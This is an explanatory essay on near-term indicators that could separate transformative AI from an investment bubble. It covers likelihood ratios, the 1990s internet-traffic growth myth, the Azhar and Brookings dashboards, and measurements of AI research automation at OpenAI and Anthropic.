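# Near-term indicators that would distinguish transformative AI from an investment bubble

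## The two claims and how both can be true

Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that global capital spending on artificial intelligence (AI) will exceed $1 trillion in 2026. The two main claims about this spending are that AI is transformative, meaning it will change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and that the spending is an investment bubble, meaning asset prices and investment exceed what the assets' future earnings can justify. Both can be true, because transformation depends on what a technology does to production, while a bubble depends on what investors paid for a share of the proceeds. Railways, for example, transformed whole economies and still lost money for many of the people who financed them. Evidence for one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence against the other, though people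 often treat it that way.

### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI usually means AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky conceded that it leaves much to judgement and added more specific tests. AI would pass one of them once it could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages. Because this test measures ability, AI could pass it in a year when few firms had yet put it to work and it had barely affected the economic statistics.

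Economists tend to look at growth instead. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets the threshold at total factor productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the postwar American average at about 1% a year, so the threshold is about 3–5% a year.

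That is a demanding standard. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) estimates that the revolution from about 1870 to 1914 raised annual output growth from 0.54% to 1.20%, and that the digital revolution after 1970 raised it from 1.20% to 2.50%. Each roughly doubled the growth rate. If one person requires a doubling and another a quintupling, they could read the same figures in 2029 and disagree about whether AI had turned out transformative. A forecast therefore has to specify how large an increase in growth would count as transformative.

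AI can fall short of any of these numbers and still matter a great deal. Economists call a technology general-purpose if, like electricity, it spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Some writers use "transformative" in this weaker sense too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, describe electricity and the internet as both transformative and "normal".

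### What counts as a bubble

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, start from an identity:

price = fundamental value + bubble component

An asset's fundamental value is the sum of all the cash it will earn, with each payment discounted for time and risk. A dollar due in *t* years is worth 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* dollars now, where *r* is the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and for bearing the risk. The bubble component is the rest of the price, which buyers pay because they expect to sell to someone else for more. The economist Joseph Stiglitz defined a bubble this way in 1990.

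Small changes in the assumptions can change a company's fundamental value a lot. Benartzi and Puntoni, who study business decisions, consider a company that will generate $100 of value in five years. At a 10% discount rate, it is worth about $62 today. If it instead generates $50 in ten years and the discount rate is 20%, it is worth about $8. Either set of assumptions could be reasonable for an AI firm in 2026.

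The price alone also doesn't show how much of it is fundamental value and how much is bubble. Suppose shares in the $62 company sell for $100, so that $38 of the price is bubble. That $38 pays no cash, so an investor who wants 10% a year will hold it only if they expect it to grow by 10% a year. If it does, the shares sell for $110 a year later, as would the shares of a company whose fundamental value was $100. Economists call this a rational bubble because rational investors can sustain it as long as they believe there will be a next buyer.

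Wang and Chen list six definitions of a bubble, most of which relate to this identity. The basic definition is a price above discounted cash flows. The definitions of rational, behavioural and credit-driven bubbles explain how the excess arises. In behavioural bubbles, sentiment and overconfidence push prices up. Economists associate credit-driven bubbles with Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger. An econometric bubble is a symptom, an explosive path of prices that statistical tests can detect. A segmented bubble affects only some parts of an industry.

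All of these run into a difficulty that Wang and Chen take from the economist Eugene Fama: a test for mispricing is also a test of the analyst's model of fundamental value. If an AI share looks overpriced, the market may be wrong, or the model may have left something out. Even a crash would not prove that the shares had been mispriced. Wang and Chen cite work by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi in which shares of innovative firms soar and then fall as investors learn how productive a new technology is.

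### Four combinations

Since the two questions are separate, there are four possible answers.

| | Fairly priced | Overpriced |
|---|---|---|
| **Transformative** | No clean historical case; AI, if profits grow as fast as investors expect | The internet and the dot-com shares of the late 1990s |
| **Not transformative** | Cloud computing | Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency, in 2021 |

The internet was part of the digital revolution that doubled growth, yet internet shares were a terrible purchase in 1999. Benartzi and Puntoni recount that Amazon lost 94% of its value in two years and took nearly ten to recover, though it now trades at 41 times its dot-com peak. Pets.com went into liquidation less than a year after listing. Its founders had bet that people would buy pet supplies online, and online channels accounted for 55% of pet food sales by 2025.

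Dogecoin rose more than 200-fold in a few months, then lost almost all of that gain and left no comparable technology behind. Cloud computing is a less dramatic case. It is very useful, though well short of an industrial revolution by itself, and in Wang and Chen's comparison of past booms it was a source of durable cash flows for the firms that built it.

The remaining cell, transformative AI without a bubble, is the hardest to defend. Singh's *AI Bubble Signals from History* quotes the investor Jeremy Grantham, who holds that every really important new technology has had a bubble around it because everyone could see that it was important. Still, this outcome is possible in principle. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Owners of capital would then receive about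 80% more income than they would without AI, and today's share prices could turn out to be cheap.

### Who keeps the gains

"Owners of capital", however, are a much larger group than the people who hold AI shares. Value capture, the share of a technology's benefits that goes to the firms and investors who paid for it, has historically been tiny. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, studied American business from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that consumers received nearly all the benefit of technological advances. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an innovator keeps about 7% of the benefit in the first year. That extra profit then shrinks by 20% a year as patents expire, rivals imitate and better products arrive, so the innovator keeps about 2.2% over the whole life of the innovation.

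Nordhaus applied these figures to the dot-com boom. He assumed that computers, software and telecommunications made up 5% of output, and that their productivity growth jumped after 1995 from 5% to 15% a year, worth about $75 billion a year to society at first. If the firms could keep 90% of this, their value should have risen by $6 trillion, close to what their shares gained by 2000. If they kept only the historical share, the justified rise was $400 billion, so investors could have been right about the technology and still have paid fifteen times too much for the improvement.

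The 2.2% is an average across different industries, and drug companies with strong patents keep far more. But early evidence suggests that most of AI's value also goes to users. Brynjolfsson's *What is Generative AI Worth?* used choice experiments to estimate how much American adults would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The mean rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, well above estimated American revenue from generative AI. The median was only $11.40, so a minority of keen users accounts for most of the total. The total also leaves out any gains to businesses that their workers don't notice.

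Whether developers can keep more of the benefit depends on competition. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* summarises work by Athey and Morton on the forces that favour a few large providers: high fixed costs, network effects and advantages in data. The economist Jason Furman sees little sign that customers are locked in to one provider. In a conversation published in Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), he observed that Anthropic's model, Claude, will help a customer who complains about the bill move to OpenAI's ChatGPT. He added that as models improve, older ones become good enough for most purposes. But he also pointed out that even a small chance of one developer dominating the economy could justify a very high valuation, and nobody can measure that chance.

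A slower process also limits investors' returns. Korinek and colleagues explain that in standard economic models, firms can always build more machines, so in the long run the return on capital falls back to normal and the gains reach workers as wages. Capital earns extra only while its supply is catching up, so an investor in AI is betting on how long that takes.

### Layer by layer

Competition varies so much across the AI industry that a single verdict on "AI shares" would mean little. Wang and Chen therefore split the industry into layers, four of which matter most here.

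Chip makers earn high margins on real orders from identifiable customers. Those profits may depend on a chip shortage, which is a risk for shareholders. Customers who fear a shortage may order twice what they need, and the largest customers are designing their own chips. Data centres carry a timing risk, because their owners borrow for many years against equipment that may age quickly. Telecoms companies misjudged the timing of their investment in fibre-optic cable around 2000. The cable eventually proved useful, but often too late to help the companies' finances. Model developers have fast-growing revenue, heavy computing costs and competition from models that anyone can download. Application firms, which sell products that run on other companies' models, vary most. Some sell products that customers rely on in their daily work, while others add little to the underlying model and are easy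 to replace.

When the price of using an AI model falls, its developer earns less per use, but firms that build applications on the model save money. Developers' shares could therefore collapse even while AI spreads faster than ever.

Wang and Chen conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They suspect overpricing most among private model developers, application firms with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, and least among the leading infrastructure companies. This is their judgement of existing evidence, and they produce no new estimates. One weakness, which they partly acknowledge, is that the chip makers' solid revenue comes from the data-centre owners' capital spending. If the owners have overbuilt, the chip makers' fundamentals are weaker than they appear in their accounts. Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania, on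 the expert panel that Chicago Booth Review reports, said that suppliers are now funding their own customers. Campbell Harvey of Duke University replied, in effect, that this lending is small compared with the cash flows of Nvidia, the leading chip maker.

### What is in dispute, and for how long

As of December 2026, AI systems are clearly highly capable. They have proved major open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is still unclear how far and how fast this ability will spread through the economy, and who will earn from it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calls the economic effects so far disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, but allows that a massive transformation might come soon.

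According to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), many heads of AI companies expect AI to overcome the remaining obstacles and compress a century of progress into a few years. Kapoor and colleagues themselves call AI transformative but think that human and organisational change will set the pace. Jared Bernstein, who like Furman once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Krugman that AI is probably a bubble and perhaps transformational too. Furman takes different sides on different days. Krugman is also unsure, but finds the valuations hard to understand because the big spenders of the dot-com era captured so little of the gains. Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, says "It's already a bubble" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*). Steve Kaplan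 of Chicago Booth accepts that such a large bet probably endangers the wider economy but thinks the expected benefits are well worth it.

Most of the evidence that could change these people's minds is still to come, which is why the indicators should be checked one to three years ahead, from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029. Korinek and colleagues, who work with the Anthropic Institute and so have an AI developer's name on their paper, set out three scenarios that all start from the estimate that AI had a part in about 1.4% of the work done in the economy in mid-2026. By 2030 the share is 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one, and output is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. Nearly all of the divergence comes after 2027, partly because they chose the end points and drew smooth curves from a common start. But any process that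 builds on itself would look much the same in its early years, so weak economic figures in 2026 are compatible with all three scenarios. The question would be easier to answer well after 2029, but by then the companies would already have spent the money, so the answer would be less useful.

A bubble has no such timetable. Wang and Chen note that a market can look overpriced for years, and that earnings can catch up with prices without a crash. Furman called Tesla's shares a bubble in April 2017, and they have risen about 2,000% since. If AI shares are still high at the end of 2029, that alone will be weak evidence about whether investors overpaid in 2026, and it will be more useful to look at how much cash the assets have earned by then.

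## How to tell whether an indicator can separate them

Like high share prices in 2029, many of the figures people cite about AI are quite likely whether or not the claim in question is true. Readers can check a figure in advance by estimating its likelihood ratio, which is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A figure with a ratio of 3 is three times as probable if the claim is true, while one with a ratio of 1 is equally probable either way and should not change anyone's mind, however striking it looks.

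### How far an observation should move a belief

Suppose someone puts the probability that AI is transformative at 40%. Expressed as odds, that is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Bayes' rule gives the new odds once an observation comes in:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

If an observation has a probability of 0.6 if AI is transformative and 0.2 if it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 3. Seeing it raises the odds that AI is transformative from 2/3 to 2, or the probability from 40% to 67%. Rising investment is a much weaker indicator. It might have a probability of 0.9 if AI is transformative and 0.8 if it isn't, because companies spend according to what they expect and may expect a transformation that never comes. The ratio is then 1.125, which raises the probability from 40% to only 43%.

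| | Probability if transformative | Probability if not | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good indicator | 0.6 | 0.2 | 67% | 25% |
| Rising investment | 0.9 | 0.8 | 43% | 25% |

The last column shows that the belief would drop to 25% whether investment failed to rise or the better indicator failed. The drop is the same because each disappointing result is twice as probable if AI is not transformative (0.8 against 0.4 for the better indicator, and 0.2 against 0.1 for investment). So investment is worth watching in case it fails to rise, even though a rise means little.

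These probabilities are judgements, but people who disagree about AI can still agree on a ratio beforehand. With a ratio of 3, someone who starts at 20% should move to 43%, and someone who starts at 70% should move to 88%.

An indicator's likelihood ratio is easy to inflate by comparing transformative AI with a weak alternative. A hundred million users would be very improbable if AI failed completely, but quite probable if it were about as useful as cloud computing. Both outcomes count as "not transformative", and the second is the more serious alternative.

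Whether AI is transformative and whether AI companies are overvalued are separate questions, so an indicator needs a likelihood ratio for each. For example, fierce competition between model developers makes it more likely that their shares are overpriced, but that competition is about equally likely whether or not AI is transformative.

### Timing, gaming and publication

An indicator also has to move by 2029. Economic growth may change too slowly for that, but the returns on chips should be visible by then. LIMS's *AI's double bubble trouble* reports an estimate by the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren that about a third of AI capital spending goes into short-lived assets such as graphics chips, which stay useful for the most advanced work for about three years. If that is right, chips bought in 2026 have to earn back most of their cost by the end of 2029, whereas railway owners could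 wait decades to earn back the cost of their track.

Some quantities are easier to manipulate than others. Odlyzko (2005), in *Technobubbles*, compared the internet boom with the British railway mania of the 1840s. Everybody knew what railways did, so promoters could not exaggerate their traffic much. They could still manipulate their accounts, and George Hudson, the dominant figure in the industry, paid high dividends out of capital. Counting bits on a network or visits to a website leaves more room for judgement than counting railway passengers. The same is true of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, which are the usual measure of AI use.

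Someone also has to keep publishing the figure. Until the end of 1994, the US National Science Foundation funded the internet's main long-distance links and published how much traffic they carried. That network closed in 1995, and CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, describes the following years as having no real data. The official series stopped just before investors most needed it. Many AI figures come from private companies that could stop releasing them at any time.

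### Indicators with a common cause

The likelihood ratios of two indicators can be multiplied only if the indicators are independent of each other once we know whether AI is transformative. Two such indicators with a ratio of 3 each would raise a 40% belief to 86%, because the odds would rise from 0.67 to 0.67 × 3 × 3 = 6.

Suppose they are a chip maker's sales and the number of data centres under construction. Spending by the same few cloud companies drives both. Someone who has already seen the chip sales would expect the construction in any case, perhaps with a probability of 0.9 if AI is transformative and 0.8 if it isn't. The ratio for construction is then 1.125 instead of 3, and the belief ends up at 69% instead of 86%. In general, for a claim *T* and observations *A* and *B*:

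P(*A* and *B* | *T*) = P(*A* | *T*) × P(*B* | *A*, *T*)

The last term is the probability of *B* given that *A* has happened. People who multiply separate ratios ignore that condition, which makes them far too confident when one event, such as a change in a few companies' budgets, can move several indicators together.

### The internet-traffic case

In the late 1990s, much of the telecoms industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. The U.S. Department of Commerce repeated the figure in *The Emerging Digital Economy* (April 1998) and credited it to UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies. In a message to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) traced the department's reference to a paper from the company Inktomi, which credited UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. Dreazen found in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms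 to Build Fiber Glut* (Wall Street Journal, 2002) that the Federal Communications Commission's only source was WorldCom, UUNET's owner. An investor who treated the government reports as independent confirmation of the company's claim was therefore counting the same evidence twice.

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then researchers at the telephone company AT&T, examined the evidence themselves and estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998) that the Internet was growing about 100% a year. In *Growth of the Internet* (2001), they updated their figures for American backbone traffic, using the National Science Foundation's records up to 1994 and their own estimates after that.

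| December | Terabytes a month |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 |
| 1992 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days was nearly true from the end of 1994 to the end of 1996, when traffic grew about 92-fold, doubling every 112 days. Growth then fell back to roughly a doubling each year, by which Coffman and Odlyzko meant growth of 70% to 150%. If traffic had kept doubling every 100 days after 1996, it would have reached about 37 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, more than a thousand times the actual amount.

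Simple arithmetic on public data was enough to refute the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko started with the 15 terabytes a month of late 1994 and doubled that figure every three months for six years. Shared among 500 million users, the resulting traffic would have come to about 1.5 million bits per second for each user, around the clock. Most users had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

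Some academic networks also published their traffic. On the link from the United States to SWITCH, the Swiss network, traffic grew by 88% a year between 1996 and 2001. JANET, the British network, doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998 and announced that use of the new link was brisk. But Coffman and Odlyzko looked up the daily statistics on JANET's website and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. On weekdays, the link went from nearly 60% full to about 35% full.

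Academic networks might not have been typical, and commercial carriers kept their figures private. According to Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery*, analysts had to piece together an overall view from incomplete and sometimes inaccurate data. An investor in 1998 therefore couldn't have known the precise growth rate, but could have ruled out 12.5-fold growth.

Few investors did so, partly because UUNET's executives and their audience were often talking about different things. Odlyzko concluded that between 1997 and 2001 O'Dell and John Sidgmore, another executive, were mostly describing the capacity of UUNET's own network, while the press and the public took them to mean traffic on the whole internet. At a conference in 1998, Sidgmore answered a question about traffic with figures for capacity, and apparently neither he nor the questioner noticed. By the end of 2000, O'Dell was writing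 that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold.

But misunderstanding doesn't explain everything. In September 2000, UUNET's chief operating officer told the Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years. Dreazen also cites people familiar with the company who said it routinely counted capacity as traffic. WorldCom denied intentionally misleading anyone.

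Many engineers knew the claim was false and kept quiet. Odlyzko's *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (2010) collects their recollections. Newcomers at small companies tended to believe the claim because their own traffic was growing so fast, in one case 1,000-fold in two years. Veterans at large companies could see from the traffic they exchanged with UUNET that it was false. Some stayed silent out of loyalty to colleagues. Genuity, a smaller backbone company, feared that reporting slower growth would make it look as if it was losing market share. The claim also helped anyone who wanted a bigger budget.

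AT&T's internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, unaware that two AT&T researchers had found slower growth. When Odlyzko showed the evidence to its managers and engineers at the end of 2000, many seemed disappointed. But AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so if total traffic was only doubling, the company's market share was doubling each year.

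Investors had good reason to hope the claim was true. In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand. Two years later, according to Dreazen, companies were using only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States. Prices for capacity had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, and most long-distance data carriers had filed for bankruptcy.

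The internet proved transformative anyway. Traffic that doubles every year grows about 1,000-fold in a decade, and traditional telephone networks were growing at only about 10% a year. The true figure was good evidence about the technology, but weak evidence about the shares unless compared with the growth of capacity, which on the Swiss link was 165% a year against 88% for traffic. Even that comparison needs care because, as Odlyzko noted, users will pay for spare capacity to get faster responses. An investor would also have needed to know what customers were paying.

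### Azhar's five gauges

Azeem Azhar tries to tell a boom from a bubble with a dashboard of five indicators read together: "economic strain" (AI capital expenditure as a share of GDP), "industry strain" (investment divided by revenue), "revenue momentum", "valuation heat" and "funding quality". Nolan (2025) explains in *AI isn't a bubble—but it's showing warning signs* that zero or one red gauge means a boom, two mean caution, and three or more mean a bubble. In Azhar's view, valuations in a bubble drift away from what the assets can realistically earn, while in a boom the earnings eventually catch up.

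His evidence is that in every past bubble he has studied, including railways in 1872 and telecoms in 2000, at least three gauges were red before the crash. That makes three red gauges very probable in a bubble. But a likelihood ratio also requires the probability of three red gauges in a boom that ended well, which his argument omits. The gauges also aren't independent. Economic strain and industry strain both rise with investment, and revenue affects both industry strain and revenue momentum, so one sharp rise in investment or one bad year for revenue could turn two gauges red.

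Azhar considers industry strain the most important gauge, and it does bear directly on overvaluation. In November 2025 it was red, with investment at about six times revenue. Early in 2026 Azhar reported that this ratio had fallen from 6.1 to 4.7 in five months and that no gauge was red. He expected the ratio to drop below 3 by the second quarter. But 4.7 is still higher than the telecoms bubble's peak, which he puts at just over 4. He replies that AI's ratio is falling, whereas in past bubbles it rose. That's a reasonable argument, but it relies on the ratio's direction instead of its level.

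The ratio also depends heavily on whose spending is counted. *The State of the AI Economy*, a summary of research by Azhar's firm Exponential View, puts generative AI on course for $175 billion of revenue in 2026. The ratio of investment to that revenue is 3.7 using Azhar's figure of $650 billion for the largest cloud companies, and 5.7 using Goldman Sachs's projection of $1 trillion worldwide, a difference larger than the improvement Azhar reported.

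Economic strain alone doesn't show whether AI is transformative or overvalued. *is ai bubble* (2025), a repost of an essay by Azhar, attributes more than a third of American GDP growth to data-centre construction and warns that this dependence could be dangerous if the momentum falters. The dependence would make a slump more damaging, but it isn't evidence that one is coming. Funding quality also bears on how damaging a slump would be, though lenders accepting poor terms may be a sign of overpricing too. Valuation heat is evidence only about overvaluation, and it is only as reliable as the earnings forecasts behind it. Revenue momentum is the only gauge that also helps identify transformation, but it is weak evidence because sales of a merely useful product can grow very fast from a small base.

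Azhar says he would change his mind if industry strain climbed back towards 6, funding worsened, or chips lost their value before earning back their cost. He also allows that AI could be a speculative bubble that works out over twenty years, as the dot-com boom did.

### The six Brookings factors

Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025) says experts can rarely forecast bubbles and proposes monitoring six things instead. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which attributes the findings solely to the author.) Investment should stay in balance with potential revenue, although no central database tracks the total. Delays in building data centres could put that revenue at risk. Adoption has to be fast and broad to produce the projected sales. High prices would help justify the spending, but competition could hold them down. Public trust matters because it has historically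 gone along with adoption.

Adoption matters most for judging transformation, if it is measured by how much work people do with AI and not just by how many have tried it. Competition matters for judging overvaluation because it determines how much of the benefit companies can keep. Prices matter for both, since high prices help AI sellers but slow adoption.

Construction times are a poor indicator. Brookings treats delays as a threat to revenue, while Azhar treats the queue for power and data centres as a sign that demand exceeds supply. If the same delay fits both accounts, its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Trust matters mainly through its effect on adoption, so a survey of trust adds little once the adoption figures are in. Brookings lists companies' spending plans but sets no threshold or deadline for judging any of the six, so a reader could find support in them for almost any conclusion.

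| Indicator | List | Bears on transformation? | Bears on overvaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of investment | Both | Hardly | Only when set against revenue |
| Investment divided by revenue | Azhar | No | Yes |
| Revenue growth | Azhar | Weakly | Yes |
| Share prices against earnings | Azhar | No | Yes, if the earnings forecasts are sound |
| Quality of funding | Azhar | No | Somewhat |
| Construction times | Brookings | No | Hardly |
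| Adoption | Brookings | Yes, if it measures depth of use | Weakly |
| Price of AI products | Brookings | Yes, low prices help | Yes, low prices hurt sellers |
| Competition | Brookings | No | Yes |
| Public trust | Brookings | Only through adoption | Only through adoption |

Most of the useful entries are in the last column. That is reasonable, since both lists are meant to answer a question about a bubble. But a reader who finds no sign of a bubble in them learns very little about whether AI will transform the economy.

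### Common errors

A crash in AI shares is only weak evidence that the technology has failed. Kedrosky's *Nine Charts on the AI Boom* (2026) reports that China's STAR 50, a share index full of AI companies, rose 64% through June 2026 and then fell 40% by late October, ending slightly below where it started. AI itself did not get worse over those four months. Shares can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the technology. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) attributes a record one-day points fall in Taiwan's main index to uncertainty about American data-centre policy. Suppose a 40% fall at some point in three years has a probability of 0.5 if AI is transformative and 0.6 if it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that AI is transformative should then lower that to about 36% after seeing such a fall.

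High usage doesn't prove high returns, though treating it as proof is just as common. At the end of 2000, American mobile phones generated about 1,500 terabytes of traffic a month, less than a tenth of what the internet's backbones carried. Yet Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that basic internet connections earned less than half as much as mobile phones did. Token counts have the same problem. According to *The State of the AI Economy*, a 10% cut in the price of tokens raises usage by 12–18%. Revenue therefore rises by only about 1–6%, and the seller has to pay for the extra computing.

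People can also choose their indicators, or how they measure them, after seeing the data. When Azhar's industry-strain gauge turned red in 2025, Nolan noted that this was partly because Azhar had switched from revenue forecasts to actual revenue over the previous twelve months. The new method is better, and the change went against Azhar's own view that AI is not a bubble, but readings from before and after the change are not comparable.

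Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* guards against this with fixed rules. It simulates how an economic series would behave if past patterns continued, then compares the real figures with the simulations. A figure at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of explosive growth driven by AI, and one at or below the 20th counts against it. Even if nothing has changed, an indicator has a 5% chance of reaching the top category. With ten independent indicators, there is a 40% chance that at least one will, so one strong reading out of ten means little unless somebody chose that indicator beforehand.

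## Automation of research inside AI companies

The automation of AI research and development, meaning the use of AI to do parts of the research and engineering that produce better AI, is one indicator worth choosing in advance. If AI is going to change how people work, AI companies should be among the first places to change. Their staff know the tools well and get new models before customers do, and much of their work is programming, which today's models are good at. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the use of coding agents (programs that write, run and correct code with little supervision) has grown faster among the company's researchers than on its other teams.

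AI companies also differ from other early adopters because they can use their product to improve it. Automating their research gets them better AI sooner, and that AI can speed up the next round of research as well as work at other firms, such as accounting. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, but acknowledge that scarce computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could weaken it. Even a strong loop would not guarantee a transformed economy by 2029, since Kapoor and colleagues may be right that organisations change slowly however capable the models are. But it would make a transformation more likely, and would do so well before productivity statistics could show one.

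### Inputs, process and outputs

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. They chose some to check whether people can still oversee the research, which matters for safety but provides little evidence about the economy. The rest fall into three groups, to which the table adds a few measures that AI companies already publish.

| | What to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Capital's share of research spending, how companies divide their computing power, number of researchers, spending on agents | Companies can buy more than they use well |
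| Process | How researchers spend their time, staff surveys, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, tasks that agents finish unaided | A faster step may not speed up the whole |
| Outputs | Scores on tests of AI research, randomised comparisons of humans and AI, capability gained per year | The cause of a change may be unclear |

Input measures are the easiest to collect but the least informative. For example, capital's share of research spending rises when agents replace researchers, but also when chips become more expensive or a company trains a larger model. Output measures come closest to what a forecaster wants to know. Process measures fall in between, and the best ones record whether an agent needed help, because an agent that needs constant help from an expert saves much less labour than one that doesn't.

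Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. This helps less when several metrics rise for the same reason, such as when a good new model increases spending on agents, code volume and the number of experiments within a month.

### OpenAI's measurements

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reads a chart of median spending as showing about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses the jump came when staff gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

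Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. These figures measure time spent, so an agent that runs all day and fails counts as much as one that succeeds.

OpenAI also reported that its researchers contributed code faster and that in August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in a main internal support channel, apparently because agents were answering their questions. From January to July, agents' success rates rose at several levels of task difficulty, but more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which attempts had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded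 those with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' work.

OpenAI warns against reading too much into these figures. It doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and slow the rest. Its computing power also grew over the same period, which could explain some of the extra experiments. It counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and support staff. By its own measurements, OpenAI met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September, though its definition covers only well-defined tasks under human direction.

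### How a faster part speeds up the whole

Suppose coding is half of a researcher's work and AI makes it eight times faster. A project that took 100 days now takes 50 days for the other work and 6.25 days for the code, or 56.25 days in all. The whole has become only about 1.8 times faster. In general, if a share *β* of the work becomes *g* times faster, the speed of the whole rises by a factor of:

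1 / ((1 − *β*) + *β*/*g*)

If coding were half the work of research, even instant coding could at most double the speed of research. If coding were 90% of the work, making it eight times faster would make research as a whole 4.7 times faster. The overall speedup therefore depends more on how much of the work AI can do than on how fast AI does that part.

Researchers also need computing power to run their experiments, and faster coding doesn't supply any. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests this rough rule:

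research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If researchers work 1.8 times faster with the same computing power, research as a whole becomes only about 1.4 times faster. Doubling its pace through labour alone would require researchers to work about 3.5 times faster. These estimates depend on guessed exponents, but there is some evidence that computing power is scarce. On 7 August, OpenAI imposed extra security restrictions on work with Astra, and over the next week the chips allocated to training models of that class fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, so OpenAI's researchers evidently already had other uses for them.

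### What eight times as much code implies

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Anthropic measured eight times as much code, whereas the example above assumed that each piece of code took an eighth of the time. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even engineers who could code instantly would complete only twice as many projects and so write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the extra code partly replaces other work, as when a researcher runs more experiments instead of thinking longer about which to run, or that much of it has little value.

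Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, worked out what follows if the code is as valuable as before. His simplest model is one that economists often use for production:

research output = (code)^*β* × (other work)^(1−*β*)

If *β* is one half and other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa then varied *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other work. The simple model has *σ* = 1. At *σ* = 0, research requires code and other work in fixed proportions.

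| *σ* | Speed-up in coding needed to explain 8 times as much code | Share of time then spent coding | Rise in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column barely changes. If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers shift their time to that work, so only an enormous gain in coding speed could explain so much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding and a smaller gain is enough. The two effects nearly cancel when code output rises about 7.4-fold (*e*²), which is close to Anthropic's figure, but they will stop cancelling if output keeps growing. If code output rises 20-fold, the same equations imply that research output rises between 3.4-fold (*σ* = 0.5) and 6-fold (*σ* = 2).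 Code volume will therefore become a worse guide to research output as it grows.

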